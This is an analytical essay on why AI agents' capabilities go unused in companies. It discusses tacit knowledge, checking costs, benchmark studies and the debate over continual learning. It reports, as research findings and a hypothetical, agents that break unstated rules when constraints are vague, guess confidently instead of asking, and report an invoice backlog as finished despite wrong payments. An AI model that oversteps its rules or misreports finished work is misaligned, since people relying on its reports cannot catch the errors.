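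Anthropic compared the length of turns in Claude Code with an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, so they don't show that people use at most about a seventh of the model's ability.

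The five hours are the time a person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent seven times as fast would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes, so the two figures could describe the same task.

A turn is also different from a task, since Claude Code records two turns if a programmer answers one question halfway through a job. METR's tasks have clear instructions, a computer can usually mark the results, and failure harms nobody. A company might well refuse to run its payroll with an agent that fails half the time, and it wouldn't be neglecting a useful ability by refusing.

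Estimates of what the models can do have since become even less certain. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Even if the units matched, the size of the gap would depend heavily on which end of the interval one chose.

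### Tasks AI could do and tasks people give it

Comparing tasks avoids the problem of time being measured in two different ways. In March 2026 the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory looked at which tasks in each occupation a language model could speed up, and which ones people were already using Claude for. They called the first measure theoretical exposure and the second observed exposure.

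The theoretical figures come from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated the tasks in O*NET, an American database that covers about 800 occupations. A task scored 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would also need extra software, and 0 otherwise. For observed exposure, Massenkoff and McCrory counted a theoretically possible task as covered if it appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude. They gave it full weight if Claude did the task with little human involvement, and half weight if Claude assisted a person. They then averaged across the tasks in each occupation, counting a task more if workers spend more time on it.

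In computing and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94% and observed exposure was 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any single occupation, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, were in occupations with no observed exposure.

Subtracting observed exposure from theoretical exposure does not show how much capability is unused, because the two percentages measure different things. If an occupation has ten equally long tasks, all rated 1, and every worker uses Claude for every task but stays involved throughout, its theoretical exposure is 100%. Its observed exposure is only 50%, because assisted use gets half weight. Half the capability appears to be unused, even though workers already use AI for everything it could speed up. If all the observed use in computing jobs were assisted, the 33% would correspond to tasks that take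 up 66% of working time, and most of the gap would disappear. Some of the use is automated, so the true figure must be between 33% and 66%.

Observed exposure also leaves out everything people do with ChatGPT and other rivals, which understates use. But it can overstate use too, because once a task passes the threshold, it counts as covered for the whole occupation, even if most workers never give it to an AI. The 33% therefore doesn't mean that AI does a third of the work in computing, or that a third of the people in those jobs use it.

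The theoretical figures are uncertain too. They reflect what language models could do in early 2023, so they probably miss some of what agents can do now. They also leave out obstacles that would remain even with a perfect model. For example, Eloundou and colleagues gave the top score to authorising drug refills, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen Claude do it. Massenkoff and McCrory list legal restrictions, software requirements and the need for human checks among the general reasons why use might fall short of what models can do.

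Massenkoff and McCrory found that 97% of the tasks they observed were ones Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible. This is some evidence that the ratings identify the right kinds of work. But it covers only tasks for which people already use AI, and the size of the overhang depends on whether the ratings are right about the tasks for which they don't.

Anthropic's June report added a third measure, reported exposure, by asking about 9,700 Claude users what share of their work AI could already do entirely on its own. Their estimates were generally higher than observed exposure for their occupations and lower than theoretical exposure. This suggests that some capability goes unused, but less than the theoretical figures imply. However, about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and Anthropic excluded people who seldom used Claude.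 Some of the gap between reported and observed exposure may exist only because these respondents use AI more than others in their occupations.

People with at least 15 years of work experience put the share about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year. Anthropic thinks this may be because experienced workers have built up tacit knowledge that AI can't easily copy. When it asked what AI would never be able to do, the most common answers were about judgement and awareness of context. That fits the argument that unwritten knowledge holds agents back, but the evidence is indirect. Experienced people also do different tasks from beginners, and may be more reluctant to believe that a machine could replace skills they spent years learning.

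### What a sound measure would need

To measure unused capability that is worth having, researchers would need to work out, for each of a company's tasks, whether the company would gain by giving it to an agent. That depends on how reliable the agent is and how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes an employee *H* hours, the agent gets it right with probability *p*, and briefing the agent and checking the result take *C* hours. If the check catches every mistake, and the employee then has to do the whole task again, the average saving is:

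*H* − *C* − (1 − *p*)*H* = *pH* − *C*

For a five-hour task with a 50% success rate, *pH* is 2.5 hours. If briefing and checking take half an hour, the company saves two hours on average. If they take three hours, it loses half an hour on average, even though the agent is equally capable. Checks also miss some mistakes, and losses from those mistakes reduce the saving. These losses may be trivial for a draft advertisement but very large for a tax return.

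An average success rate doesn't show which tasks an agent can do reliably. In an example from METR, an agent built on GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company could hand over the reliable tasks with little checking if it knew in advance which they were, but otherwise it would have to check everything. Companies may also want a success rate of 99%, but METR reports results only for 50% and 80%, because a 99% estimate would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

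Anthropic took a step towards such a measure in January 2026, when it weighted the tasks in each occupation by Claude's success rate and by their importance to the job. Claude succeeded less often on longer tasks, so an occupation with many long tasks that Claude could attempt would look less exposed to AI after this adjustment. But the time needed to check the work has to be measured separately, because it can vary widely between tasks with the same success rate.

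Software is unusually easy to check, since a programmer can run it and see whether it works. Anthropic's study of autonomy notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Some of the effort also falls on other people. In the JetBrains survey, 55% of those who answered said they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and it took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. A user's own estimate of time saved wouldn't include those hours.

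Anthropic's experience shows that the need to check agents' work can limit their use even where employees have ample access and enthusiasm. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 agents there were working six hours in interactive sessions for every hour an employee worked. Employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools, but human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for a person accounted for 80% of the delays in Claude sessions.

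It is unclear whether those idle agents count as unused capability. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) notes that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An agent that waits overnight for an answer may cost the company almost nothing, and a person who hurries to keep ten agents busy may approve bad work.

Saving an hour is worth more on some tasks than on others, so a sound measure would also have to account for the value of each task. In a study of researchers that Anthropic released in November 2026, data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and an estimated 27.6% of researchers' working time. But the scientists it surveyed considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*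 (2026). Saving an hour on analysis might therefore be worth less than choosing a modestly better topic to study.

A better study would draw tasks at random from the ordinary work of several companies and give them to agents with the same files and permissions as the staff. Experienced employees would judge the results, record how long checking took and estimate what each task was worth. The researchers would record which tasks the company already gave to AI. They could then repeat the tasks after the employees had briefed the agents on how the company works. Any improvement would be a direct estimate of how much capability had gone unused because the agents lacked knowledge that nobody had written down.

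## Why would unwritten knowledge make an agent fail?

Briefing an agent on a company can help only if the staff know something the agent can't find out for itself. Vendors and consultants are sure that the staff do, but tend to treat everything they know as one kind of knowledge. In *Corporate Language Model (CLM)*, Avini and Trez (2026) argue that AI keeps failing in businesses because general models don't know how a particular firm makes decisions, what exceptions its contracts contain or how its experienced staff close deals. They say this knowledge is in chat threads, voice notes and the margins of PDF files, and call it tacit. Avini is affiliated with Care Intelligence, a Brazilian AI vendor.

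But a chat thread is already in writing, so an agent with access could read it. IDC's *The knowledge your AI may never have* (2026), by an analyst at the market research firm, gives equally varied examples. One is an underwriter's sense that a risk is bad before she looks at the data. Another is knowing who really has to approve a decision, whatever the organisation chart says. The underwriter may be unable to explain what she does, but anyone in the office could name the approver. The scholars who developed the idea of tacit knowledge drew distinctions that most of this business writing leaves out.

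### Knowing more than you can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." He started from physical skills. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but can't say how she does it, and may even be wrong about it. She relies on many small movements while she attends to the road, and she rides worse if she attends to the movements instead. Polanyi thought much professional judgement works the same way. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but has to learn to recognise them in patients by practising under a teacher.

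Polanyi also cited experiments in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right moments, but named the wrong syllables when asked which ones preceded it. A wrong answer is harder for a company to deal with than no answer. An experienced credit controller who explains how she decides which customers to chase might sincerely describe a rule she doesn't follow.

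Polanyi accepted that some of this knowledge can be put into words. An observer who studies a swimmer can identify some of the movements, and this may help in training. But Polanyi argued that instructions are never quite enough, because the learner still has to learn how to combine the movements.

Ikujiro Nonaka, a Japanese management scholar, applied the distinction to companies. Nonaka (1994), in *A Dynamic Theory of Organizational Knowledge Creation*, described four ways in which people convert one sort of knowledge into another:

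- **Socialization:** an apprentice picks up a craft by watching and copying.
- **Externalization:** people find words or images for what they do.
- **Combination:** they merge and re-sort information that they already have in words or numbers.
- **Internalization:** they practise explicit instructions until these become second nature.

Agents are well suited to combining knowledge that is already written down. But Nonaka thought that people acquire tacit knowledge mainly through experience, and that without some shared experience they can hardly follow one another's thinking.

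The best-known example comes from a later book by Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi, which *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?* (Tsoukas, 2002) quotes at length. In the 1980s the Japanese company Matsushita was developing a home bread-making machine, but the prototype's bread wasn't good enough, so Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, trained with the head baker of an Osaka hotel. After repeated failures she learned to knead as he did, but neither of them could explain the technique, so the engineers came to the hotel and kneaded dough too. Tanaka called the motion a "twisting stretch" and told the engineers when the machine's propeller should move faster or more strongly. After a year of trial and error, they had added ribs inside the case to hold the dough back as the propeller turned, and the machine's bread matched Tanaka's.

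Nonaka and Takeuchi describe this as converting tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. Tsoukas objects that tacit knowledge is not a set of unwritten rules, and that Tanaka had learned far more than her phrase conveyed. He adds that even explicit knowledge takes judgement to apply, since a map is useless to someone who can't tell where she is on it. A later defence of Nonaka's theory, *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion*, places tacit and explicit knowledge on a continuum.

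The dispute matters less to someone building an agent than to a philosopher. Matsushita needed only enough of the baker's knowledge for one machine to make a good loaf, and it got that. But Tanaka's phrase was useful partly because the engineers had handled dough themselves. An instruction such as "be flexible with long-standing suppliers" may likewise mean very little to an agent, even if it means a good deal to a clerk who has dealt with those suppliers.

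The sociologist Harry Collins separated three kinds of tacit knowledge that earlier writers, including himself, had mixed together. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) calls knowledge somatic if it lies in what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, such as the rules of a language or the sense of how to ride in traffic. Relational tacit knowledge is whatever people could describe but haven't, which may be because they are keeping a secret or because they don't realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins calls the second case "mismatched saliences" in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*.

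Collins points out that all three kinds feel the same to a person who lacks them, and that they usually occur together. This may be why business writers treat them as one. IDC's article introduces the subject with a chess master and a surgeon, but an agent that pays invoices doesn't need a surgeon's physical skill. Most of the knowledge it lacks is probably relational. Some is collective, such as a shared sense of how late a payment can be before the supplier takes offence.

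Collins believes that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee". Even if he is right, a machine might still acquire it. His own example is the rules of language, which language models follow because they learned from a vast number of texts. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues that the models can also infer what experts know from their decisions and put it into words. This weakens the claim that an agent can't acquire knowledge that people can't express. But the model needs a record of the decisions and of what the expert could see when she made them. A payment record shows that a contractor received the money, but not that the clerk rang the finance director first.

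### Easy to say, costly to move

An agent may also lack knowledge that people could easily put into words. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an economist's case against central planning, Hayek (1945) stressed knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper who earns his living by filling half-empty steamers could easily tell a planner which ship has room today. But such facts are countless, change constantly, and are spread across many people. Statistics don't solve the problem, because they lump together things whose differences may matter to a decision. Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot", who could learn most of what he needed to know about the rest of the economy from prices.

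An agent that works only from head-office records is somewhat like Hayek's central planner. The comparison is imperfect because an agent can search far more paperwork than any planning board could have read in 1945. But Hayek's objection still applies to facts that are never written down, or are written down only after the decision.

Eric von Hippel's *“Sticky Information” and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994) treats the same difficulty as a cost. It defines the "stickiness" of information as the extra spending needed to get it to a given place in a form that a given person can use. Information may be sticky because it is tacit, because there is a lot of it, because the recipient lacks the background to use it, or because its owner charges for it. The paper cites a study of 26 projects that moved technology between countries, in which passing on the know-how took 19% of a project's cost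 on average and as much as 59%.

Von Hippel and his colleague Marcie Tyre also studied 27 breakdowns of machines that assembled circuit boards. The machines' designers worked in a laboratory two or three hours' drive from the plant. They visited the plant to watch a machine fail, took the results back to the laboratory, and often had to go again. On average, the work moved between the plant and the laboratory about twice per problem. None of the facts they eventually used was very hard to send. But nobody could tell which facts would matter until someone had worked on the problem at the plant, so the alternative to visiting was to send the laboratory practically everything about the plant.

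A scientist Collins interviewed in the 1970s, quoted by von Hippel, described the same problem with copying another team's gravitational-wave detector. The crucial detail might be how the builder glued on the sensors, and the builder might forget to mention that his technician always weighed them down with a copy of *Physical Review*.

Unwritten knowledge can be hard to hand over even when each piece of it is simple. For example, a manager might ask a clerk to write down everything an agent would need to know about paying invoices. The clerk could answer almost any particular question in a few seconds, but she couldn't list all the questions the agent would need answered.

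### Four reasons an agent might not know

For an agent in an accounts department, it helps to separate four cases that the business argument runs together.

| Case | Example | Could someone state it on request? |
|---|---|---|
| Never written | The finance director expects a call before any payment to one contractor | Yes, once someone thinks to ask |
| Written, but scattered or out of date | The manual names an approver who left in March, and an email names her successor | Yes, and the agent might find it unaided |
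| Known only by practice | A senior clerk can tell when a repair bill looks padded | Only in part |
| Disputed | Purchasing wants small suppliers paid at once, and finance wants to wait 60 days | Yes, but the answer depends on whom one asks |

Scattered and outdated documents are a problem of search and upkeep, not of tacit knowledge. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) describes process knowledge as fragmented across documents, many of them designed for human readers. Giving each agent its own instructions can make this worse, because staff update some copies of a rule and forget others, and different agents interpret the same rule differently. An agent also cannot simply trust the newest document, because an email from last week may announce a permanent change or describe a favour a manager did for one supplier.

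Asking people what they know is less reliable when the knowledge exists only in practice. The senior clerk might say she looks for round numbers, when in fact she questions a bill because this firm has never needed three days to mend a boiler. Her past decisions might be better evidence than her explanation, if the company kept them with the bills.

Business writers say least about cases where staff disagree. Avini and Trez point out that a firm's definition of a "qualified opportunity", meaning a sales lead worth pursuing, can differ from the usual one. It can also differ between the firm's sales and marketing departments. Each department would confidently give its own definition, and more interviews wouldn't reveal the right one because the firm has never chosen. Staff can work this way for years by settling each case as it comes up. But an agent that applies one department's definition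 to every lead settles the dispute in that department's favour, even though no manager has decided that it should.

### From a missing fact to a wrong payment

Suppose a manager tells an agent to clear the backlog of unpaid invoices by the end of the month. The agent has the invoices, the purchase orders, the procedure manual and permission to pay.

An agent may begin with the wrong goal. For example, a manager might want to clear the queue of unpaid invoices and ask an agent to pay every supplier on the last day of the month, while the finance director wants to hold on to cash until a large customer has paid. The two would normally have settled this in an informal conversation. The agent pays the suppliers as asked, and the company has to borrow.

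An agent may also accept approval from the wrong person. Suppose a company's manual requires the head of operations to approve any purchase above a certain amount. She left in March, and an email gave that power to someone else. The agent finds the manual and accepts a signature from her former deputy, whose right to sign ended when she left.

The agent misses the exception for the contractor because each step it takes is correct. It reads the invoice, matches it to an order, confirms the price and pays, but nobody calls the finance director. The padded repair bill goes through in much the same way, because its hours and rates match the contract.

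Nothing in this sequence alerts the agent or the manager. The totals add up and the agent reports that it has finished. Only someone who already knew the missing facts could see that something was wrong.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how different kinds of missing information affect agents. They adapted 48 computer tasks and wrote a complete version of each, plus six others in which the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which files were off limits) were vague or absent. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total.

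When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the context was unclear, they used on average about 66,600 more tokens than with complete information, without succeeding more often. When the constraints were unclear, the agents usually finished the job but broke a rule that the instructions had left out or stated vaguely. Completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that kept to the rules fell by 73.0 points.

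The 73 points don't measure how often this would happen in an office. Huang and colleagues deliberately gave the agents tools they could use to break the rules, and a real company might never have granted them. The contrast between the two effects is more informative, because a manager can see that a task is unfinished, but a finished task that broke an unwritten rule looks like a success.

Agents could in principle ask for the knowledge they lack. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that requested clarification had received complete information, much of the unfinished work would have been completed, but most of the rule violations would still have occurred. This makes sense because an agent has a reason to ask when it doesn't know what to produce, but not when it has never heard of a rule.

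Agents in another test were bad at asking for help even when they had good reason to ask. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built three to five gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks by removing information, making it vague or adding a contradiction. The agents could ask a simulated colleague questions. They solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts when given complete information, but only 4–24% when they had to judge for themselves when to ask. They often filled a gap with a confident guess.

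That test is harsh, because an agent has to close every gap in a task to pass. A typical task has four gaps, so an agent that found each one 70% of the time, independently, would find all four only 0.7⁴ ≈ 24% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also chose gaps that an agent couldn't get past by guessing. The models they tested in early 2026 have since been superseded. They also found that a fairly small model could be taught to ask better questions and solve more tasks, and that what it learned on one type of task carried over to the other.

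But an attentive agent could have noticed the gaps in their tasks. One task was to count the "quick pit stops" in motor races, with no definition of "quick". The contractor's invoice contains no undefined word, so an agent that was very good at asking about unclear instructions could still pay it without calling first.

*Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes the usual sequence in software work at large companies, in which an agent breaks an unstated convention, an engineer corrects it, and the agent tries again and breaks another. The failed attempts and corrections build up in the text the model works from, which can make its later answers worse. Much of this work falls to senior engineers, because they know the conventions.

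IDC's analyst reports a different reaction among experienced staff. When they feel that an AI system's answer is off but can't say why, they either spend hours checking everything or quietly stop using the tool. This is the analyst's impression from conversations, not a survey result. Simple arithmetic shows why careful staff might do either.

### A hundred invoices

Imagine that a company receives 100 supplier invoices. Written policy is enough to deal with 80 of them, and the other 20 turn on exceptions that nobody has written down. An agent handles 98% of the ordinary invoices correctly. It also gets 40% of the exceptions right, perhaps because the policy happens to give the correct answer or an old payment offers a clue. The expected number of correct results is:

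80 × 0.98 + 20 × 0.40 = 78.4 + 8 = 86.4

The agent gets about 14 invoices wrong, and 12 of those are exceptions. A demonstration using only ordinary invoices would show 98% accuracy, so an agent that impressed a buyer in a meeting could disappoint the accounts department a month later.

The company's savings depend on whether the agent can tell which invoices are exceptions. If it can't, any of the 100 might be wrong, so people have to check them all instead of only the 20 exceptions.

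Suppose handling an invoice by hand takes 10 minutes, so all 100 take 1,000 minutes. Checking the agent's work on each invoice takes 6 minutes, because the checker has to consider whether some unwritten exception applies. When the checker finds a mistake, someone has to redo the whole invoice.

| What people do | Time saved | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 100 invoices | 264 minutes | 0 |
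| Check only the 20 exceptions | 760 minutes | 1.6 |
| Handle the 20 exceptions themselves, without using the agent's attempt | 800 minutes | 1.6 |

In the first row, the agent's correct results save 864 minutes of work, but checking takes 600. In the other two rows, the agent saves 800 minutes on the ordinary invoices, but one or two mistakes go unchecked. Ignoring the agent's attempts at the exceptions is slightly better than checking them, because an attempt that is right 40% of the time saves 4 minutes on average and takes 6 to check.

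Now suppose somebody teaches the agent to handle 90% of the exceptions correctly, but it still can't tell them apart from ordinary invoices. Its overall score rises from 86.4% to 96.4%, but people still have to check everything, and the company saves only 364 minutes. It would have saved more than twice as much if the agent had stayed at 40% on the exceptions but learned to recognise them. A list of the suppliers with special arrangements might therefore be worth more, at first, than a full account of the arrangements.

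The agent is unlikely to flag exceptions perfectly, though. If it flagged 15 of the 20 exceptions and 10 ordinary invoices by mistake, people would check 25 invoices. Among the other 75, the agent would get about 3 of the 5 exceptions wrong, and 1.4 of the 70 ordinary invoices. Nearly 6% of the unchecked payments would be mistaken, compared with 2% if the flags were perfect. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the mistakes cost.

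### New employees start with the same gap

One objection is that every new employee lacks this knowledge too. Hayek remarked on how much people have to learn in any occupation after they finish their formal training. Bakal compares agents with newly hired engineers, who also spend weeks and months guessing at conventions, breaking rules that nobody mentioned and taking up their senior colleagues' time. Companies hire people all the time and carry on working, so unwritten knowledge alone doesn't explain why a firm that can use a new clerk can't use an agent.

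New employees don't need perfect documents, but they make up for missing knowledge in ways that companies seldom arrange for agents. A new clerk usually starts with simple invoices and a low spending limit, while someone checks her work. She hears the colleague next to her call the finance director and asks why. When she makes a mistake, she remembers the correction, and she gradually learns which colleague to ask about what. Her colleagues also expect her to be ignorant, so they volunteer warnings that they would never think to put in a manual.

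Much of this learning happens without anyone writing anything down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) describes how difficult laboratory techniques become routine. As scientists spend time together, newcomers come to find obvious what they once did not, and some practices spread even though nobody can state them. Without such contact, scientists can struggle to repeat a result. Collins reports that Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat a Russian group's measurements of how long a sapphire crystal vibrates, partly because they lacked the group's tacit knowledge.

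An agent often has none of this contact. It sees only the messages and files that somebody has connected to it, and it doesn't hear phone calls. Unless the company saves a correction where the agent will find it, the agent may repeat the mistake the next day. It also works fast enough to repeat a mistake on thousands of invoices before anyone notices, while a new clerk might process only a few dozen before her supervisor checks them.

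The agent also has advantages. It can read years of correspondence before it handles its first invoice, which no new clerk would do, and a correction saved in the right place can reach every copy of it at once. So the comparison with new employees doesn't settle whether agents need more help than people do, but it suggests checking whether they improve with correction. A clerk might well get only 40% of the exceptions right in her first week. If she still got only 40% right after three months of corrections, her manager would stop blaming the manual and begin to doubt her ability to learn. Some researchers have the same doubt about agents.

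## Do agents lack company knowledge, or ability?

People who study companies' slow use of agents disagree about how much of it is due to the models' limits. OpenAI's executives have argued that the models are ready and users need to catch up. Critics reply that companies have good reason to hold back because the models can't learn a job the way a person does.

### Ready models, unready users

In February 2026, Chatterji complained that employees give AI tasks that are too small or too big. He also called closing the gap between what models can do and how people use them "the biggest story in AI in 2026". Semafor found this a fascinating admission for an AI company to make, because good technology, such as Betamax, has often failed for lack of users.

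Simo, then OpenAI's head of product, made the same case, but her plans gave the critics some support. She listed "organizational memory" among the things OpenAI's models would get better at in 2026, and promised a workplace ChatGPT that would understand a company's documents, systems and workflows. If the models still needed better memory to fit into a company, both they and their users had catching up to do.

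Usage data supports both explanations. OpenAI's own staff use agents far more heavily than customers who have the same models, but use by its large customers rose suddenly in early 2026, which may mean they had been waiting for a better product.

In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans blames the product. He suggests that OpenAI talks about a capability gap to avoid saying that it lacks clear product-market fit, meaning a product that enough people want and keep using. His evidence comes from consumers. ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users, but only 5% of users paid, and 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. Evans doubts that a better model would necessarily help someone who can't think of anything to ask ChatGPT this week.

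Companies are different customers, since an employer can redesign a job around a tool and tell people to use it. But another of Evans's points does apply to them: he distrusts plans to connect many complicated products through one simple interface, because real work soon produces an exception that needs the original product's screens and a human decision. If he is right, better design could increase the use of agents without any change in the model or the company information it has. For example, an invoicing product might show the clerk each doubtful payment beside the original bill, so she could check it in seconds.

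### Patel's case against the models

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks AI has yet to transform companies because the models aren't capable enough. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he called the common explanation that any technology takes a long time to spread through the economy "cope", an excuse that lets people ignore how much the models still can't do (Patel, 2025).

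Patel argues that most jobs require many small judgements that depend on the company, the person and the day, so nobody can train a model for all of them in advance. At a dinner, a biologist told him and an AI researcher about deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher called this a textbook problem and said it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and it isn't worth building a separate training process for each small task in each laboratory. In his view, the laboratory needs an assistant that can apply a colleague's comments to the next slide.

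Patel also points out that AI companies pay suppliers to build environments where models practice using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He reasons that a model that could learn on the job wouldn't need this practice, so the companies must expect their models to keep lacking that ability. This is weaker evidence than the slides. Almost every office uses a browser, so it makes sense to teach that skill once during training, as Patel accepts. A company that was unsure whether its models would soon learn on the job would also buy the environments.

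Companies hire people all the time, and Patel thinks they would find an AI with human abilities much easier to take on. It could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes and pick up whatever the company's other AI workers had learned. It would also be less risky than hiring a stranger, because the company could copy an AI worker it had already tested. Companies have not rushed to employ such workers, so Patel concludes that AI developers have not yet built them.

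Patel supports this with a comparison from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes asked anyone who expects AI to enter the economy slowly to explain how skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants do it immediately. But Byrnes (2025) was describing a future AI. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, he wrote that a present-day language model would "crash and burn" if asked to found a company and run it for years. His comparison therefore suggests how quickly a much more capable AI would spread, but it doesn't measure how far today's agents fall short.

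"Immediately" is also too strong. An accountant who moves abroad may need a new licence and have to start in a junior job. Companies give new employees help that they seldom arrange for agents, and without it she might well seem to lack ability too.

Patel's last piece of evidence is money. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put the revenue of AI developers four orders of magnitude lower. If wages are $30 trillion, that implies revenue of $3 billion, which was too low even in December 2025, and AI revenue has grown rapidly since. In any case, revenue depends on the price of AI as well as on how much work it does:

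AI revenue ÷ wages = share of work done by AI × price of AI work relative to human work

If AI revenue is a thousandth of wages and AI work costs 30% as much as human work, as it did for some agents in the network security test that Clark described, AI does about 0.3% of the work. If AI work costs 1% as much, AI does 10%. Both shares are far below what a complete substitute for office workers would do, so the comparison of revenue with wages is good evidence that no such substitute is on sale. But it doesn't explain why AI does so little of the work, which is what OpenAI and Patel disagree about.

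Patel and OpenAI also set different standards, so they could both be right. Patel asks whether an AI can take over whole jobs, and he reserves the term "artificial general intelligence" for something that could completely automate 95% of knowledge work jobs. OpenAI asks whether people could get more out of the models they have. If an agent could do a third of a clerk's tasks but her employer gave it none of them, the agent would fail Patel's test, yet there would still be a large overhang.

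### Would better notes be enough?

Patel thinks agents lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving from their own experience after release. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and these normally stay fixed afterward. The model can also use its context, the text available to it during a session, but a correction given there is lost when the session ends unless a person or the agent saves a note of it.

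Patel had made this complaint in June 2025, after spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast. He scored them five out of ten at tidying transcripts and choosing clips to publish. He was more troubled that they didn't improve, because he could rewrite their instructions but couldn't coach them. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs another AI company, agreed with him about continual learning, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more optimistic and said in August 2025 that there was some evidence of progress.

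In his newsletter, Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied to the June essay. He called continual learning, as Patel presents it, "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He argued that models already adapt quickly to what they read, but he knew of nobody who had put all the relevant material from their job into a form a model could easily use. Lambert himself had never tried giving a model everything he had published in the newsletter, although its estimated 500,000 tokens would have fitted into an existing model's context. He expected products to handle such material better in 2026, and thought something like rapid learning might follow in 2027. In his view, the results would look the same as human learning, although the models would not learn as people do.

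Lambert's example also shows a problem with his argument. Published articles are codified knowledge, but even a complete archive of them wouldn't show why he cut a paragraph or abandoned a topic. A model might infer some of that from his drafts, if he had kept them.

Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, used an analogy to criticize the idea of learning from notes. A student who has never played the saxophone tries it, fails, and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, fails too, and adds to them. Patel thinks no amount of writing would let a later student play well on the first attempt, because at some point a player has to build up the experience herself. He expects the same of many skills that AI will need at work.

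This is Polanyi's point about cyclists again, and how much it matters depends on what the agent needs to know. One sentence is enough to tell an agent to call the finance director before paying a certain contractor. A note about who took over from the head of operations would be just as easy to write and use. The analogy fits the senior clerk who can tell when a repair bill looks padded but can't fully explain how. If most of what agents lack is easy to write down, Lambert's remedy would help a lot, even if Patel is right about saxophones. No one has measured how much of a typical company's unwritten knowledge is easy to write down and how much is like the clerk's.

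Patel predicts several changes that companies would notice if models started to learn from experience. A programmer can now begin a project with Codex and finish it with Claude Code, and loses little by switching. If a model had spent months learning about a company, replacing it would be like dismissing an experienced employee and hiring an intern. AI developers could then charge more, and might withhold their best models from companies that refused to let the developers train on their work. Patel also expects that releasing a model early would become more valuable, because its users would be improving it.

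Large companies might benefit most from agents that learn. If learning changed the full set of weights, each company would need its own version of the model, and a version runs efficiently only when it handles many simultaneous requests. Patel estimates that DeepSeek V3 is most efficient when it handles more than 2,400 requests at once. A version serving a single user might be less than a hundredth as efficient. Small firms might therefore have to rely on notes long after large ones had agents that learned.

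These predictions suggest a test of which kind of learning companies are buying. A company that keeps its lessons in text files can give them to another supplier's agent, so switching should stay fairly easy. If companies find that a new agent does much worse than the old one with the same files, some of the knowledge must be in the old agent's weights.

The two men also differ on timing. In December 2025, Patel guessed that human-level continual learning was five to ten years away, though he expected developers to release something they would call continual learning within a year.

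### One mistake, two descriptions

Suppose the invoicing agent pays the contractor without calling the finance director. OpenAI could say the agent lacked information, because nobody had told it about the call, while Patel could say it lacked ability, because a competent new clerk would have found out. It is often impossible to tell these explanations apart from records of how people use agents. Anthropic, for instance, found that 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, a single category that covers both.

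An experiment can better separate a lack of company knowledge from a lack of ability. Researchers would run the same agent on the same job twice, once in its usual working environment and once with the missing rule added to its instructions. They would also need to know whether a capable newcomer could have discovered the rule.

| When the agent has the rule | Could a newcomer have found it? | What the agent lacked |
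|---|---|---|
| It succeeds | No | Information |
| It succeeds | Yes | The ability to find out, which a briefing can replace |
| It still fails | Either | The ability to do the task |

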